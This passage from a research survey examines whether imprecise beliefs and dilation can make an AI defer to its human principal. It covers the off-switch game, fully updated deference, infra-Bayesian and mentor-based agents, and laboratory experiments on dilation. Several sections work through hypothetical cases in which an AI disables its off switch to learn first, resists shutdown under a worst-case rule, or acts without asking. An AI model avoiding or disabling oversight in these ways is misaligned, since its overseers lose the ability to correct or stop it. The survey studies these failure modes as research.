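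Neth describes a general dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, support interesting proofs about deference, but many real agents won't satisfy them. Weaker assumptions apply to more agents but support only weak conclusions. Allowing imprecise beliefs is one of the weaker assumptions, and it doesn't guarantee deference, because an AI with such beliefs may reject information and may also reject the principal's decision.

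Clark notes that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide. An AI with imprecise beliefs can have the same preference. Suppose the AI whose belief has widened to 0.2–0.8 has a free test that is right 90% of the time. For each probability q in the set, acting only after a positive result is worth 0.9q − 0.1(1 − q), or q − 0.1. Deferring to a principal who is always right is worth more, q. But if the principal errs 15% of the time, deferring is worth q − 0.15, so the test is better for every q in the set.

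### Doubt that cannot be averaged out

In Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference, the AI averages the utility functions that remain possible into one fixed function, Ū. A credal set blocks this step, because an AI with imprecise beliefs has many sets of weights, and therefore many averages, with no grounds for picking one. What the AI does then depends on its decision rule.

In the earlier example, an AI has learned that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose its probability for paperclips is between 0.2 and 0.8, it can learn nothing more, and people would achieve 60% of the best result if they took over. An AI with a single probability of 0.8 would keep control and make paperclips, which it values at 0.8. An AI using the worst-case rule values paperclips alone at 0.2, staples alone at 0.2, splitting production at 0.5 and handing over control at 0.6, so it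 lets people take over.

Yet the worst-case rule has put another fixed function in the place of the average:

V(a) = the lowest value of Ū(a) under any member.

If people would achieve only 45% of the best result, V favours splitting production, and the AI has a reason to resist being switched off. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore still holds in a weaker form. An AI that has finished learning still ranks its options by a fixed standard, though hedging and people's choices score higher under this standard than under the average a confident AI would use.

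E-admissibility replaces the single average with a collection of averages and lets the AI act on any one of them. When people would achieve 60%, both E-admissibility and maximality permit the AI to hand over, make only paperclips or make only staples. Under both rules, the AI's doubt remains after it has seen all the evidence and still affects which choices are allowed, but being allowed to hand over doesn't give the AI a reason to do so.

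Designers could add a tie-break: defer whenever the rule permits it. Dilation would then work in favour of deference, because a wider set keeps every probability for the plan that the narrower one contained and adds more, so an AI that was allowed to defer before the message is still allowed to afterwards. In all three cases above, the AI would let the principal decide. It would also defer to a principal who is right only 20% of the time, losing an average of 0.3 on each plan. And the tie-break is doing most of the work. A precise AI with a bonus for deferring would behave in much the same way, so the result owes less to uncertainty than to an instruction to defer. (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also asks for unranked options, but as part of the AI's model of human preferences.)

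A harder problem is the assumption that the AI can learn nothing more. Yudkowsky pointed out that if people's choices reflect their wishes well enough to make deferring worthwhile, the AI can learn from those choices. In the running example, one verdict from a reliable principal moves every probability in the set to 0 or 1, however wide the set was. If the AI does not know how the verdict relates to the principal's wishes, it remains uncertain after the verdict, but then deferring has no guaranteed value.

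Dilation from another source can therefore keep an AI in doubt until it asks the principal, and the AI may have new doubts about new plans. But once the principal has answered a question, dilation can't give the AI a lasting reason to ask it again.

### Who knows what

A principal who always decides correctly must know everything relevant to the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) does not assume the principal knows this much. Its human and AI want the same thing and reason perfectly with precise beliefs, but each sees only part of the situation.

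In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The AI has obtained some code, which is equally likely to be legacy code, meant for version 1.0, or modern code, meant for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

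| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since legacy code does little harm on the wrong system. No other policy does as well, so a perfectly rational AI avoids the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational too.

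Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, deference does not rise steadily as the human learns more or the AI learns less.

Another version of the example has three equally likely operating systems and two kinds of code:

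| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the AI to ask every time and for the person to approve only on version 2.0. The average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the AI does best to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, which the person then approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the AI defers less often. With the extra knowledge, the two can avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case, but only if the person can infer from the AI's request that the code is B.

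An AI can also defer less when it knows less, as another of their examples shows. Letting the AI and the human communicate does not reliably increase deference. If the AI can report everything it sees, it can always defer, but when the channel is limited, adding a single possible message can take the AI from always asking to almost never asking. Information can have the same effects on deference even when the human ignores what the AI's request implies, so these effects do not come only from coordination between the two.

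These results count against any plan to secure deference by keeping an AI uncertain about what its principal wants. In the first file example, suppose the AI has legacy code and its probability for version 2.0 widens from 0.5 to a range between 0.2 and 0.8, while the person keeps the same policy. Asking is a poor choice at every probability in that range, because the person approves on the system where legacy code fails. Running the code is now worth between −0.2 and 2.2, so the worst-case rule has the AI switch itself off. Widening the belief never leads it to ask.

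Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round and that both players know its structure. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice. The AI serves the shared payoff when it declines to ask, so deferring less is a problem only if that payoff leaves out something the human cares about. They think this is likely, because payoff functions can't express every human preference.

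### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, is the most developed attempt to build AI agents on sets of probabilities. Its agents follow the worst-case rule. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares this to imagining an adversary who chooses the probability distribution.

Using a set of probabilities is meant to address the problem of hypotheses missing from the prior. An agent can't contain an exact model of a world more complex than itself, and the world includes the agent and other people's models of the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the problem with a predictor called Omega, who chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no, and a bet on the answer wins 1.1 or loses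 1. A Bayesian called Bob sees a favourable bet. But Omega can foresee Bob's answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times in four, so Bob loses 0.475 per round on average. An infra-Bayesian called Ingrid includes every way Omega might choose in her credal set, finds that any bet has a negative worst case, and refuses to play.

Infra-Bayesian updating differs from conditioning every member of the set in a way that matters for deference. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes and implements the rule. For each member, the agent records the expected value from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out. It adds this to the value of what can still happen, then looks for the worst case. Its later choices therefore agree with the plan it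 would have made at the start.

This changes the costly-asking case, in which the AI starts at q = 1/2, asking lowers the payoff by 0.3, and the relay has just sent "yes". If the relay had sent "no", the AI would have asked, and under a member of the set with relay accuracy r, asking would have been worth (1 − r) − 0.3. Each message had probability 1/2, so each branch gets half the weight.

| Choice after "yes" | Worst case after conditioning every member | Total if r = 0.2 | Total if r = 0.8 | Worst case with the other branch included |
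|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Act | −0.6 | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

With the other branch included, the AI asks, as it would have before the message. A member of the set that gives asking a poor expected result after a "yes" gives it a good one after a "no", and the two cancel. With this update, the AI keeps to its original plan without the willpower that resolute choice required. The update would not make the AI defer to a principal whose own accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8, because the original plan already has a worst case of −0.3 there.

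Aryal and colleagues' experiments show a drawback of the worst-case rule, although they do not test deference and their agents have nobody to ask. In one experiment, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The first gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second, even if the first keeps giving rewards more often. Aryal and colleagues regard this as correct because an adversary could be making the first option look attractive. An AI that treated its principal's wishes this way would never learn them.

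In another experiment, the option with the higher reward may hide a trap with a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1% hit the trap in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right estimate did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent never hit the trap, but its median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-calibrated Bayesian agent.

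### Agents that call on a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of models of the world and can defer at any step to a mentor, such as a human. They prove that, given an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind is very likely never to cause an unprecedented event. The agent comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero, so using a worst-case rule over a set of models does not keep this agent deferring permanently.

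Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a similar goal with a single prior. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards in familiar conditions, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If the best policy it can find has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes control until the agent's confidence recovers. With L = 100 and rewards otherwise at their maximum, a 2% chance of getting stuck at a reward of −100 is enough to trigger the handover.

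The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn. The chance of doing so is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, so routine deference fades much as it does in the ordinary off-switch game. Deference in strange circumstances need not fade, because Ebtekar and Cohen prove that any event a sufficiently short program could detect will, if it happens at all, happen first under a mentor.

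Ebtekar and Cohen present their single prior as an alternative to the worst-case rule over several priors. Their agent becomes deferential again because of the chance of a very bad outcome in unfamiliar conditions and an override that the designers wrote. It never considers whether the mentor deserves to be followed, so doubts about the mentor's judgement can't lead it to refuse. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the mentor, who must know a safe action whenever control passes to them.

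## Experiments on whether people's beliefs widen

Economists have looked for dilation in the laboratory by giving people a message they can't interpret and seeing whether a bet becomes less attractive to them. These experiments can show whether dilation describes how people learn, but not whether widening one's beliefs is rational. They are also weak evidence about an AI, which may update quite differently from people. And because they record prices and choices rather than beliefs, every test of dilation is partly a test of the rule people use to turn beliefs into choices.

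### A message that may be false

The closest counterpart of the relayed message is an experiment in Shishkin and Ortoleva's *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023). A subject can win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds fifty balls of each of two colours. A computer draws the ball, and also draws a chip from a bag of a hundred chips in two colours and unknown proportions. It reports the ball's true colour if the chip is one colour and the opposite colour if the chip is the other. The subject clicks on the reported colour to acknowledge it, picks a colour to bet on, and then goes through a list of guaranteed amounts to show how much money the bet is worth to them.

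Without the report, the bet wins with probability 1/2. If a subject thinks the share of truthful chips is anywhere from 20% to 80%, either report widens the probability of winning to 0.2–0.8, whichever colour the subject picks, just as the relay widened q. Assuming subjects care only about money and value each extra dollar equally, an ambiguity-averse subject who conditions every member of the credal set and follows the worst-case rule would cut the price from $10 to $4. An ambiguity-seeking subject who looks at the best case would raise it to $16. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same predictions because here, as with White's coin, it drops no member of the set.

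To measure attitudes to ambiguity, the experiment also had subjects price a bet on an urn of unknown composition. Subjects who priced it clearly below the bet on the 50/50 urn were classed as ambiguity averse, and those who priced it clearly above were classed as ambiguity seeking. The working paper *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) gives figures for 89 of 91 Princeton undergraduates, and the published article shows the same pattern. The table shows how the price of the bet on the 50/50 urn changed after the report.

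| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Median change | Price fell | No change | Price rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | $0 | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | $0 | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking | 17 | +$1 | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their prices, which should have fallen. Once Shishkin and Ortoleva left out two people who had priced the 50/50 bet at $18.50, the more averse of these subjects did not lower their prices by more than the others did.

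Careless pricing, rather than widened beliefs, could explain some of the 31% whose prices fell, even though only 3% of neutral subjects lowered theirs. The price of the 50/50 bet is used to measure both a subject's attitude to the unknown urn and the change in price after the report. Someone who carelessly sets that price too high will look averse to the unknown urn and will also seem to mark the bet down after the report. Setting it too low makes a subject look ambiguity-seeking and makes the price seem to rise, so Shishkin and Ortoleva advise caution about the increase among the ambiguity-seeking subjects, of whom there were only 17. The lack of a fall among most averse subjects is more secure, because this kind of error would have helped to produce a fall.

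Subjects also chose between going without the report and receiving it along with a change of up to $5 in the prize. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects valued the report at zero, and 37% valued it negatively. However, 43% of the neutral subjects also valued it negatively, which dilation can't explain. They may have preferred an easier question.

A widened belief need not lower the price a subject puts on the bet, because subjects picked their colour after seeing the report. A subject who follows the worst-case rule could choose by tossing a coin, as in Pedersen and Wheeler's betting game, and the bet would still be worth $10. But a coin toss would have given the same protection against the unknown urn, which the typical averse subject priced $2.50 below the 50/50 one. Coin tossing could therefore explain the result only if these subjects used it for the report but not for the urn.

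### Drawing balls and putting them back

Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, replaced the unreliable report with draws from an urn of unknown composition. In their first experiment, 66 undergraduates priced a bet worth 1,500 yen on an urn with twenty blue and twenty white balls, and the same bet on an urn with forty balls in an unknown mix. They then priced the bet on the unknown urn again, first imagining that someone had drawn a blue ball and put it back, and then that the ball had been white. A computer set the mix only afterwards, using a rule too complicated for subjects to work out the odds.

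Wada and Kato assumed a contaminated credal set whose central function treats the two draws as unrelated. Under that assumption, ambiguity-averse subjects should offer less for the unknown urn than for the known one, and even less after either imagined draw. Ambiguity-seeking subjects should do the reverse. In the data, the less a subject had offered for the unknown urn compared with the known one, the more their offer for it instead tended to rise after an imagined draw.

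Part of this may come from how the comparison works. The first price of the unknown urn is used both to compare it with the known urn and to measure the effect of the draw. A student who happens to set that price too low looks averse to ambiguity, and the next price then looks like a rise. Random error therefore biases the result against the theory here, whereas in Shishkin and Ortoleva's data it biases the result in the theory's favour.

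The prediction is also doubtful because a ball drawn from an unknown urn is evidence about what the urn contains. A blue ball should make most people think blue is more likely next time, and an informative observation can prevent a contaminated set from dilating. Thirty of the students gave the same price after either colour, which suggests that they saw no connection between the draws. Of these, 60% answered as predicted, compared with 25% of the other 36. Wada and Kato conclude that the contrary results come mostly from people who expected the draws to be related.

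Their second experiment used 41 subjects and a real urn that started with five blue and five white balls. Six blindfolded students then each emptied a bag of five balls into it, either all blue or all white. An assistant twice drew a ball, showed it and put it back, and subjects priced the bet before and after each draw. The earlier pattern returned as a zigzag, in which prices that rose at one step tended to fall at the next. For 23 of the 41 subjects, the direction changed at every step, from the known urn to the unknown one and then through the two draws.

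Careless pricing would produce much of this zigzag. If a subject's four prices were independent random numbers, ten of their 24 possible orderings would zigzag, so we would expect the pattern in about 17 of 41 subjects. The initial gap between the urns and the effect of the second draw, the only two comparisons with no price in common, showed no relationship.

The prices showed no sign of dilation, but Wada and Kato found an indirect sign in a questionnaire. One subject said after the first draw that seeing the colour had made the next ball harder to predict, and nine said so after the second. Wada and Kato suggest that the subjects' sense of ambiguity was growing.

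This is weak evidence. Nine people is a small number, each subject could choose only one of five answers, and no comparison group went through the same steps with an urn whose mix was obvious. A second round of an unfamiliar task might confuse people without widening their beliefs. The urn also wasn't really ambiguous, since subjects knew how it was filled, and Wada and Kato work out the chances of each mix in a footnote.

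In the same questionnaire, 16 subjects said that after the first draw, which was blue, they thought the opposite colour was now more likely, and only two thought blue was. Given how the students filled the urn, drawing a blue ball raises the chance of blue on the next draw from 50% to about 55%. Many of the prices therefore probably reflect the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a colour is less likely to come up if it has just done so.

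### A true message that lowers the value of a bet

The best laboratory evidence for dilation involves a message that is certainly true. *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023) found that such a message can have negative value, more often among people who dislike ambiguity. An earlier version, *A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020), describes an experiment with 115 subjects in Heidelberg.

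The urn in this experiment holds 21 balls. Five are green and marked 1, five are blue and marked 2, and the other eleven are either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportion. One bet pays €10 if the ball drawn is marked 1 or 2, and the other pays €10 if it is marked 3 or 4. Both pay €4 otherwise. The unknown split between 3s and 4s doesn't affect either bet, so the chances of winning are exactly 10/21 for the first and 11/21 for the second.

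It does matter once someone announces that the ball is green. The ball must then be one of the five green balls marked 1 or one of the green balls marked 3. There could be anywhere from zero to eleven of the latter, so the first bet's chance of winning widens from 10/21 to a range of 5/16 to 1, and the second's widens from 11/21 to a range of 0 to 11/16. Announcing that the ball is blue would have had the same effect, so this is dilation in the strict sense.

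Subjects chose one of the bets on an urn after being told nothing about the ball drawn from it. They also chose one on a second urn, filled in the same way, after hearing the colour of the ball drawn from it. Every payoff on the second urn was €0.50 higher. They then chose which of their two bets to keep. Someone with precise beliefs should keep the bet on the second urn, since they could ignore the colour and still collect the extra €0.50. But 71 of the 115 subjects (62%) kept the bet on the first urn.

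The bonus is a reasonable size for this test. Kops and Pasichnichenko calculate that a subject who follows the worst-case rule and thinks the urn contains between four and seven balls marked 3 would need at least €0.48 to accept the bet with the colour known. Subjects also rated the strength of their preferences on a five-point scale. Those who gave up the bonus rated their preference an average of 1.14 points weaker on the second urn than on the first, compared with 0.41 points for the others. This fits the idea that the colour had made those subjects less sure which bet was better.

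Ambiguity aversion explains only part of the result. Of the 39 subjects who were averse to ambiguity in separate questions, 77% gave up the bonus. So did 37 of the 68 neutral subjects (54%), although they had no reason to under the theory. The published article rules out a dislike of complexity and information of ambiguous reliability as sources of the result, because neither could reproduce it.

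The experiment is also a better test of dilation than of whether people avoid information. The experimenters announced the colour before handing out the decision sheets, so nobody could refuse to hear it. The subjects preferred to bet on an urn without such an announcement, but they might still have chosen to listen out of curiosity. The result also depends on subjects believing that the two urns had similar contents. In a questionnaire, the gap between subjects' estimates for the two urns did not differ significantly between those who gave up the bonus and those who kept it.

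### Signals that are weak but not misleading

Several other experiments use signals of unknown reliability but don't test dilation, usually because subjects know which way the signal points. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023), one urn contains either nine red balls and one black one or the reverse, with equal probability. The experimenters make a second urn by adding equal numbers of red and black balls to those in the first, then show subjects a ball from it. One group knows that the experimenters added five of each colour. The other knows only that they added either none or 45 of each.

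Drawing a red ball from the second urn raises the probability of drawing red from the first to 0.82 if they added nothing and to 0.53 if they added 45 of each colour. Drawing a black ball lowers it to 0.18 or 0.47, respectively. Neither colour dilates the initial probability of 1/2, because it lies outside both intervals. Similarly, a relay known to be right more than half the time would not dilate q.

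Epstein and Halevy instead test whether a subject's initial probability equals the average of the probabilities they hold after each signal. They infer these probabilities from choices between the bet and lotteries with known odds. About 50% of the 60 subjects with the known signal roughly met this condition, compared with 32% of the 69 with the ambiguous one. The share whose later probabilities averaged below their initial probability, as they would for someone who reads every signal pessimistically, rose from 20% to 32%, and the share whose later probabilities averaged above it rose from 30% to 36%. Ambiguity about reliability therefore affects how people update, though not always in a pessimistic direction.

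Yucheng Liang compared how people reacted to signals of uncertain accuracy and to simple signals that were equally accurate on average. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, people reacted too little to the uncertain signals, particularly when the news was good. A test of dilation would instead have to compare the value of a bet before and after a message that could point either way.

*Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) used three possible messages. Shishkin and Ortoleva note that one was informative, so the design can't test dilation, which requires every message to widen beliefs. Participants' reactions depended on their attitude to ambiguity, and were much the same when the message's reliability came from a two-stage lottery with known odds.

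When news is clearly good or bad, markets show some of the pessimism that the worst-case rule implies. In *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, Bao, Duffy and Zhu found that prices overreacted to bad news of ambiguous quality and underreacted to good news. The effect was strongest when people made predictions individually and weaker when all trades took place at a single price.

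No direct replication of the Princeton or Heidelberg experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Learning under ambiguity* (2025) varied how many draws people saw before they chose, and found that seeing draws moved them closer to ambiguity neutrality. An earlier paper by Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), also titled *Learning under ambiguity*, found that people learning about newly listed shares similarly moved towards expected-utility behaviour, but remained as pessimistic as before. In both experiments, the evidence told people more about the uncertain thing itself. The results suggest that ambiguity often matters less as such evidence accumulates, which is compatible with dilation after a message that nobody can interpret.

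### Why the two main experiments disagree

In the Princeton experiment, most ambiguity-averse participants did not react to a report that should have made their bet worth less. In the Heidelberg experiment, most participants gave up money so that they could bet without a true announcement. An account of how people handle dilation should fit both results.

People may not condition every member of a credal set. Shishkin and Ortoleva see their result as support for the approach behind proxy updating, although the proxy updating formula doesn't cover their set-up. They also consider a rule by the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff under which people keep to the plan that was best beforehand, as in resolute choice.

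For the subject who thought that 20% to 80% of the chips were truthful, always betting on red is worth $10 under every member of the credal set, while betting on the reported colour is worth between $4 and $16. An ambiguity-averse planner always bets on red, so the price stays the same, while an ambiguity-seeking planner follows the report, so the price goes up. These predictions match the Princeton results for both groups.

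Neither rule explains the Heidelberg results, however. Proxy updating would divide the eleven unknown balls evenly between 3s and 4s, leaving the winning chances at exactly 10/21 and 11/21 after the announcement. Someone who keeps to a plan would choose a bet in advance and make it whatever the colour. Under either rule, the urns would differ only by the extra €0.50, which most subjects turned down.

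A person's attitude to ambiguity may also vary between questions. Both experiments compare choices about different urns and assume that this attitude stays the same, but someone might dislike an unknown urn and not mind an unknown bag of chips. In Princeton, a larger share of subjects were ambiguity-averse when the questions about the 50/50 urn came first, so the classification was not entirely stable.

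The method of payment adds to this problem. Experimenters often pay for one question chosen at random, which lets subjects spread their risk across questions. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as one combined problem, which can make them look neutral. Shishkin and Ortoleva paid this way, but used different urns and colours for each question to make hedging harder. Some of the "neutral" subjects in these experiments may therefore be ambiguity-averse.

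Misunderstanding could also have hidden dilation. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* that people's choices partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, and that further explanation moved those choices towards what models of ambiguity aversion predict. More of the Princeton subjects might have lowered their prices if they had been given a fuller explanation of what the bag of chips meant for their bet.

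The remaining possibility is that people choose which messages to take into account. The Princeton subjects had to click on the report, so they had seen it, and they didn't ignore every report. When the ball came from an urn of unknown composition, 34% of ambiguity-averse subjects raised their price after the report and 59% of ambiguity-seeking subjects lowered theirs. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may first decide whether a message is worth processing and disregard it if it can only do harm.

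Such selective updating would fit both experiments if people find it easier to dismiss a report that may be false than a fact they know to be true. Kops and Pasichnichenko also found that information of ambiguous reliability does not reproduce their result, which supports this explanation. However, Shishkin and Ortoleva knew of no study of selective updating of this kind, and it doesn't explain why more than half of the ambiguity-neutral subjects in Heidelberg also gave up the €0.50.

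## Studies of systems that learn preferences

Experimenters must infer people's beliefs from their choices, but an AI system's designers choose how it represents belief and can often read its probabilities directly. Research on such systems supports one firm conclusion, that an AI must represent its uncertainty if it is to defer to a fallible person. Researchers don't yet know whether an AI's beliefs about a person's wishes ever dilate.

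### Learning what a person wants from their choices

In the original off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about the human's utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, adds the step in which the robot forms that belief. The human sends the robot a record of choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses it to estimate how much the human values each option. The robot can then adopt a new option at once, keep the existing one, or propose the new one and let the human decide.

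Their example is a risotto in which only the amount of butter varies, on a scale from 1 to 9. The human prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The robot's belief is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that each assign a value to every amount of butter. A choice rules out the curves that would have led to the opposite choice. If the human never makes mistakes, the choices reveal only how the human ranks the amounts, so the robot can't recover the exact values.

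The model also allows for mistakes, which are more common when two options are close in value. The probability that the human picks x over the existing option o is

Φ( (value of x − value of o) ÷ (√2 × σ) ),

where σ is the size of the human's errors and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With σ = 1, the human picks the better option 76% of the time if it is one unit better and 98% of the time if it is three units better.

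Suppose the robot is certain of both values, and let p be the chance that the human approves x. Deferring is then worth

p × (value of x) + (1 − p) × (value of o).

This is an average of the two payoffs, so it is always less than the better one, and the robot does better by choosing for itself. In the running example, an AI that treats its best guess as certain has a q of 0 or 1, so Δ = −e, where e is the principal's error rate. A robot will therefore defer to a fallible human only if it represents its own uncertainty, and that uncertainty must also be large compared with the human's errors.

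Benavoli and his co-authors tested this with 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom supplied thirty noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, which the theorem guarantees. The more useful finding is that three ways of approximating the full distribution led to similar decisions, though they differ a good deal in how much computation they need. Their model assumes that the human and the robot both know the robot's prior, which they say is unlikely in real applications.

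### Forced choices between options a person cannot rank

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the same three authors, examines people who have to choose between options they can't rank. It models each person as having two utilities, such as comfort and price, and a weight between them that varies slightly from choice to choice.

Suppose one hotel is 3 units better than another for comfort and 2 units worse on price. The person picks the more comfortable hotel whenever the weight on comfort is above 0.4. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they will pick it about 84% of the time and the cheaper one 16% of the time. If one hotel were better on both counts, they would pick it every time.

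A robot that assumes a single utility will treat these reversals as mistakes, even though every choice fits the person's values. If it also keeps only a best estimate of that utility, it will never defer to the person. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people pick one of two answers, and call this procedure flawed from the start.

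They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and having the robot learn several utilities at once. In one demonstration, a model given 100 choices among 60 options found two utilities that would lead to the same choices. If the person makes no errors, neither acting nor doing nothing beats deferring on every utility. But where the utilities conflict, the robot can't rank its options. As with maximality, deferring is then permitted, but the robot has no positive reason to choose it.

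A person may never be able to rank the two hotels, however much the AI learns about them, but this is a fact about the person that the AI can know with certainty. In these models, the AI's own belief is a single probability distribution, so it cannot dilate.

Neth and others have objected that an AI may not have enough information for precise probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that how an AI learns is separate from what it learns about, since a learner with a precise prior can discover that someone's preferences are incomplete. This is a good answer to the complaint that a single utility misdescribes people, but it doesn't help an AI that has no basis for a single prior about, say, the reliability of a relay.

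### How machine learning builds credal sets

Other machine-learning systems do use sets of probabilities, mostly to express doubt about a prediction. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to construct them. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes several methods:

- Take every distribution within a fixed distance of the observed data, and train the system for the worst of them.
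- Start with several priors and several models of how the data arise, and apply Bayes' rule to every combination.
- Train a neural network to output an interval for each probability.
- Collect predictions from several models, and use the lowest and highest as bounds.

Another method keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. Suppose a principal has approved seven of ten similar plans, so the best-fitting approval rate is 0.7. With a threshold of one half, the AI keeps every rate that makes that result at least half as probable as 0.7 does, which gives an interval from 0.52 to 0.85. With seventy approvals out of a hundred, the interval narrows to 0.64 to 0.75. According to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), lowering the threshold towards zero admits every probability, and raising it to one leaves only the best fit. How cautious the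 AI is therefore depends partly on the threshold its designers choose.

Doubt can also come from the people who supply the data. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) lets annotators leave a label partly unspecified and builds a credal set from everything their answers allow. Applied to preferences, this would let someone answer "either of these two."

### Adding a source is not the same as conditioning

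Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, build a set of probability distributions that contains one for each source of information and every weighted mixture of them. This suits an analyst who has data from several hospitals and doesn't know which best represents the country. They acknowledge the paradox that more evidence never reduces the uncertainty, because a new source either enlarges the set or leaves it unchanged.

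If two of the principal's friends put the chance that the principal wants a plan at 0.6 and 0.7, the AI's interval is 0.6 to 0.7. A third friend's estimate of 0.65 would leave the interval unchanged, but an estimate of 0.3 would extend it to between 0.3 and 0.7, and no later opinion could narrow it again. Chau and colleagues recommend checking for outlying sources and asking whether a source with very little data belongs in the set.

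This looks like dilation, but the AI has added a member to its set, whereas conditioning only updates the members already there. Whether the interval widens depends on what the third friend says, and one new figure can move only one end, while dilation moves both ends whatever the message. A dilated interval can also narrow again when reliable evidence arrives.

If the AI conditioned on the third friend's opinion, each probability function in its set would weight that opinion by the reliability it assigns to the friend. The AI's belief would dilate, meaning its range of probabilities would widen, only if a low figure from the friend raised the probability that the principal wants the plan under some functions and lowered it under others. An AI that adds sources without conditioning could stay in doubt forever because of one eccentric friend alone.

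### What language models do when a request is unclear

Several recent studies measure how sure language models are about something a user has in mind. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question of whether further evidence can make a model less certain. The researchers gave four open models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, hints about a hidden object or city one at a time. After each hint, the model guessed and the researchers measured its confidence.

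The result depended heavily on how confidence was measured. The researchers scored how steadily confidence rose, on a scale where 1 means it rose at every turn and 0 means no trend. For the largest Llama model on the city task, the confidence it stated in words scored 0.17, while the probability it gave that the hints were sufficient to single out its answer scored 0.82.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced some hints with an exchange that carried no information, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering "yes". In the same Llama model, the average sufficiency score rose from 14% to 28% after a real hint and fell to 3% after an empty one. In the largest Qwen model, the score fell from 65% to 52% after a real hint and to 53% after an empty one, but only the fall after the empty hint was statistically significant. When the researchers instead asked the Qwen model whether its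 guess was true, its confidence rose from 52% to 67% after an empty hint.

The Qwen model's falling score is not evidence of dilation. The model was right about the city only 16% of the time, so a score of 65% was far too high, and an overconfident learner will often become less sure as it learns. The study also tested only the hint that each dialogue contained. If a model becomes less sure on hearing that the city is inland, researchers would still have to run the same dialogue with "coastal" to find out whether every possible answer has that effect.

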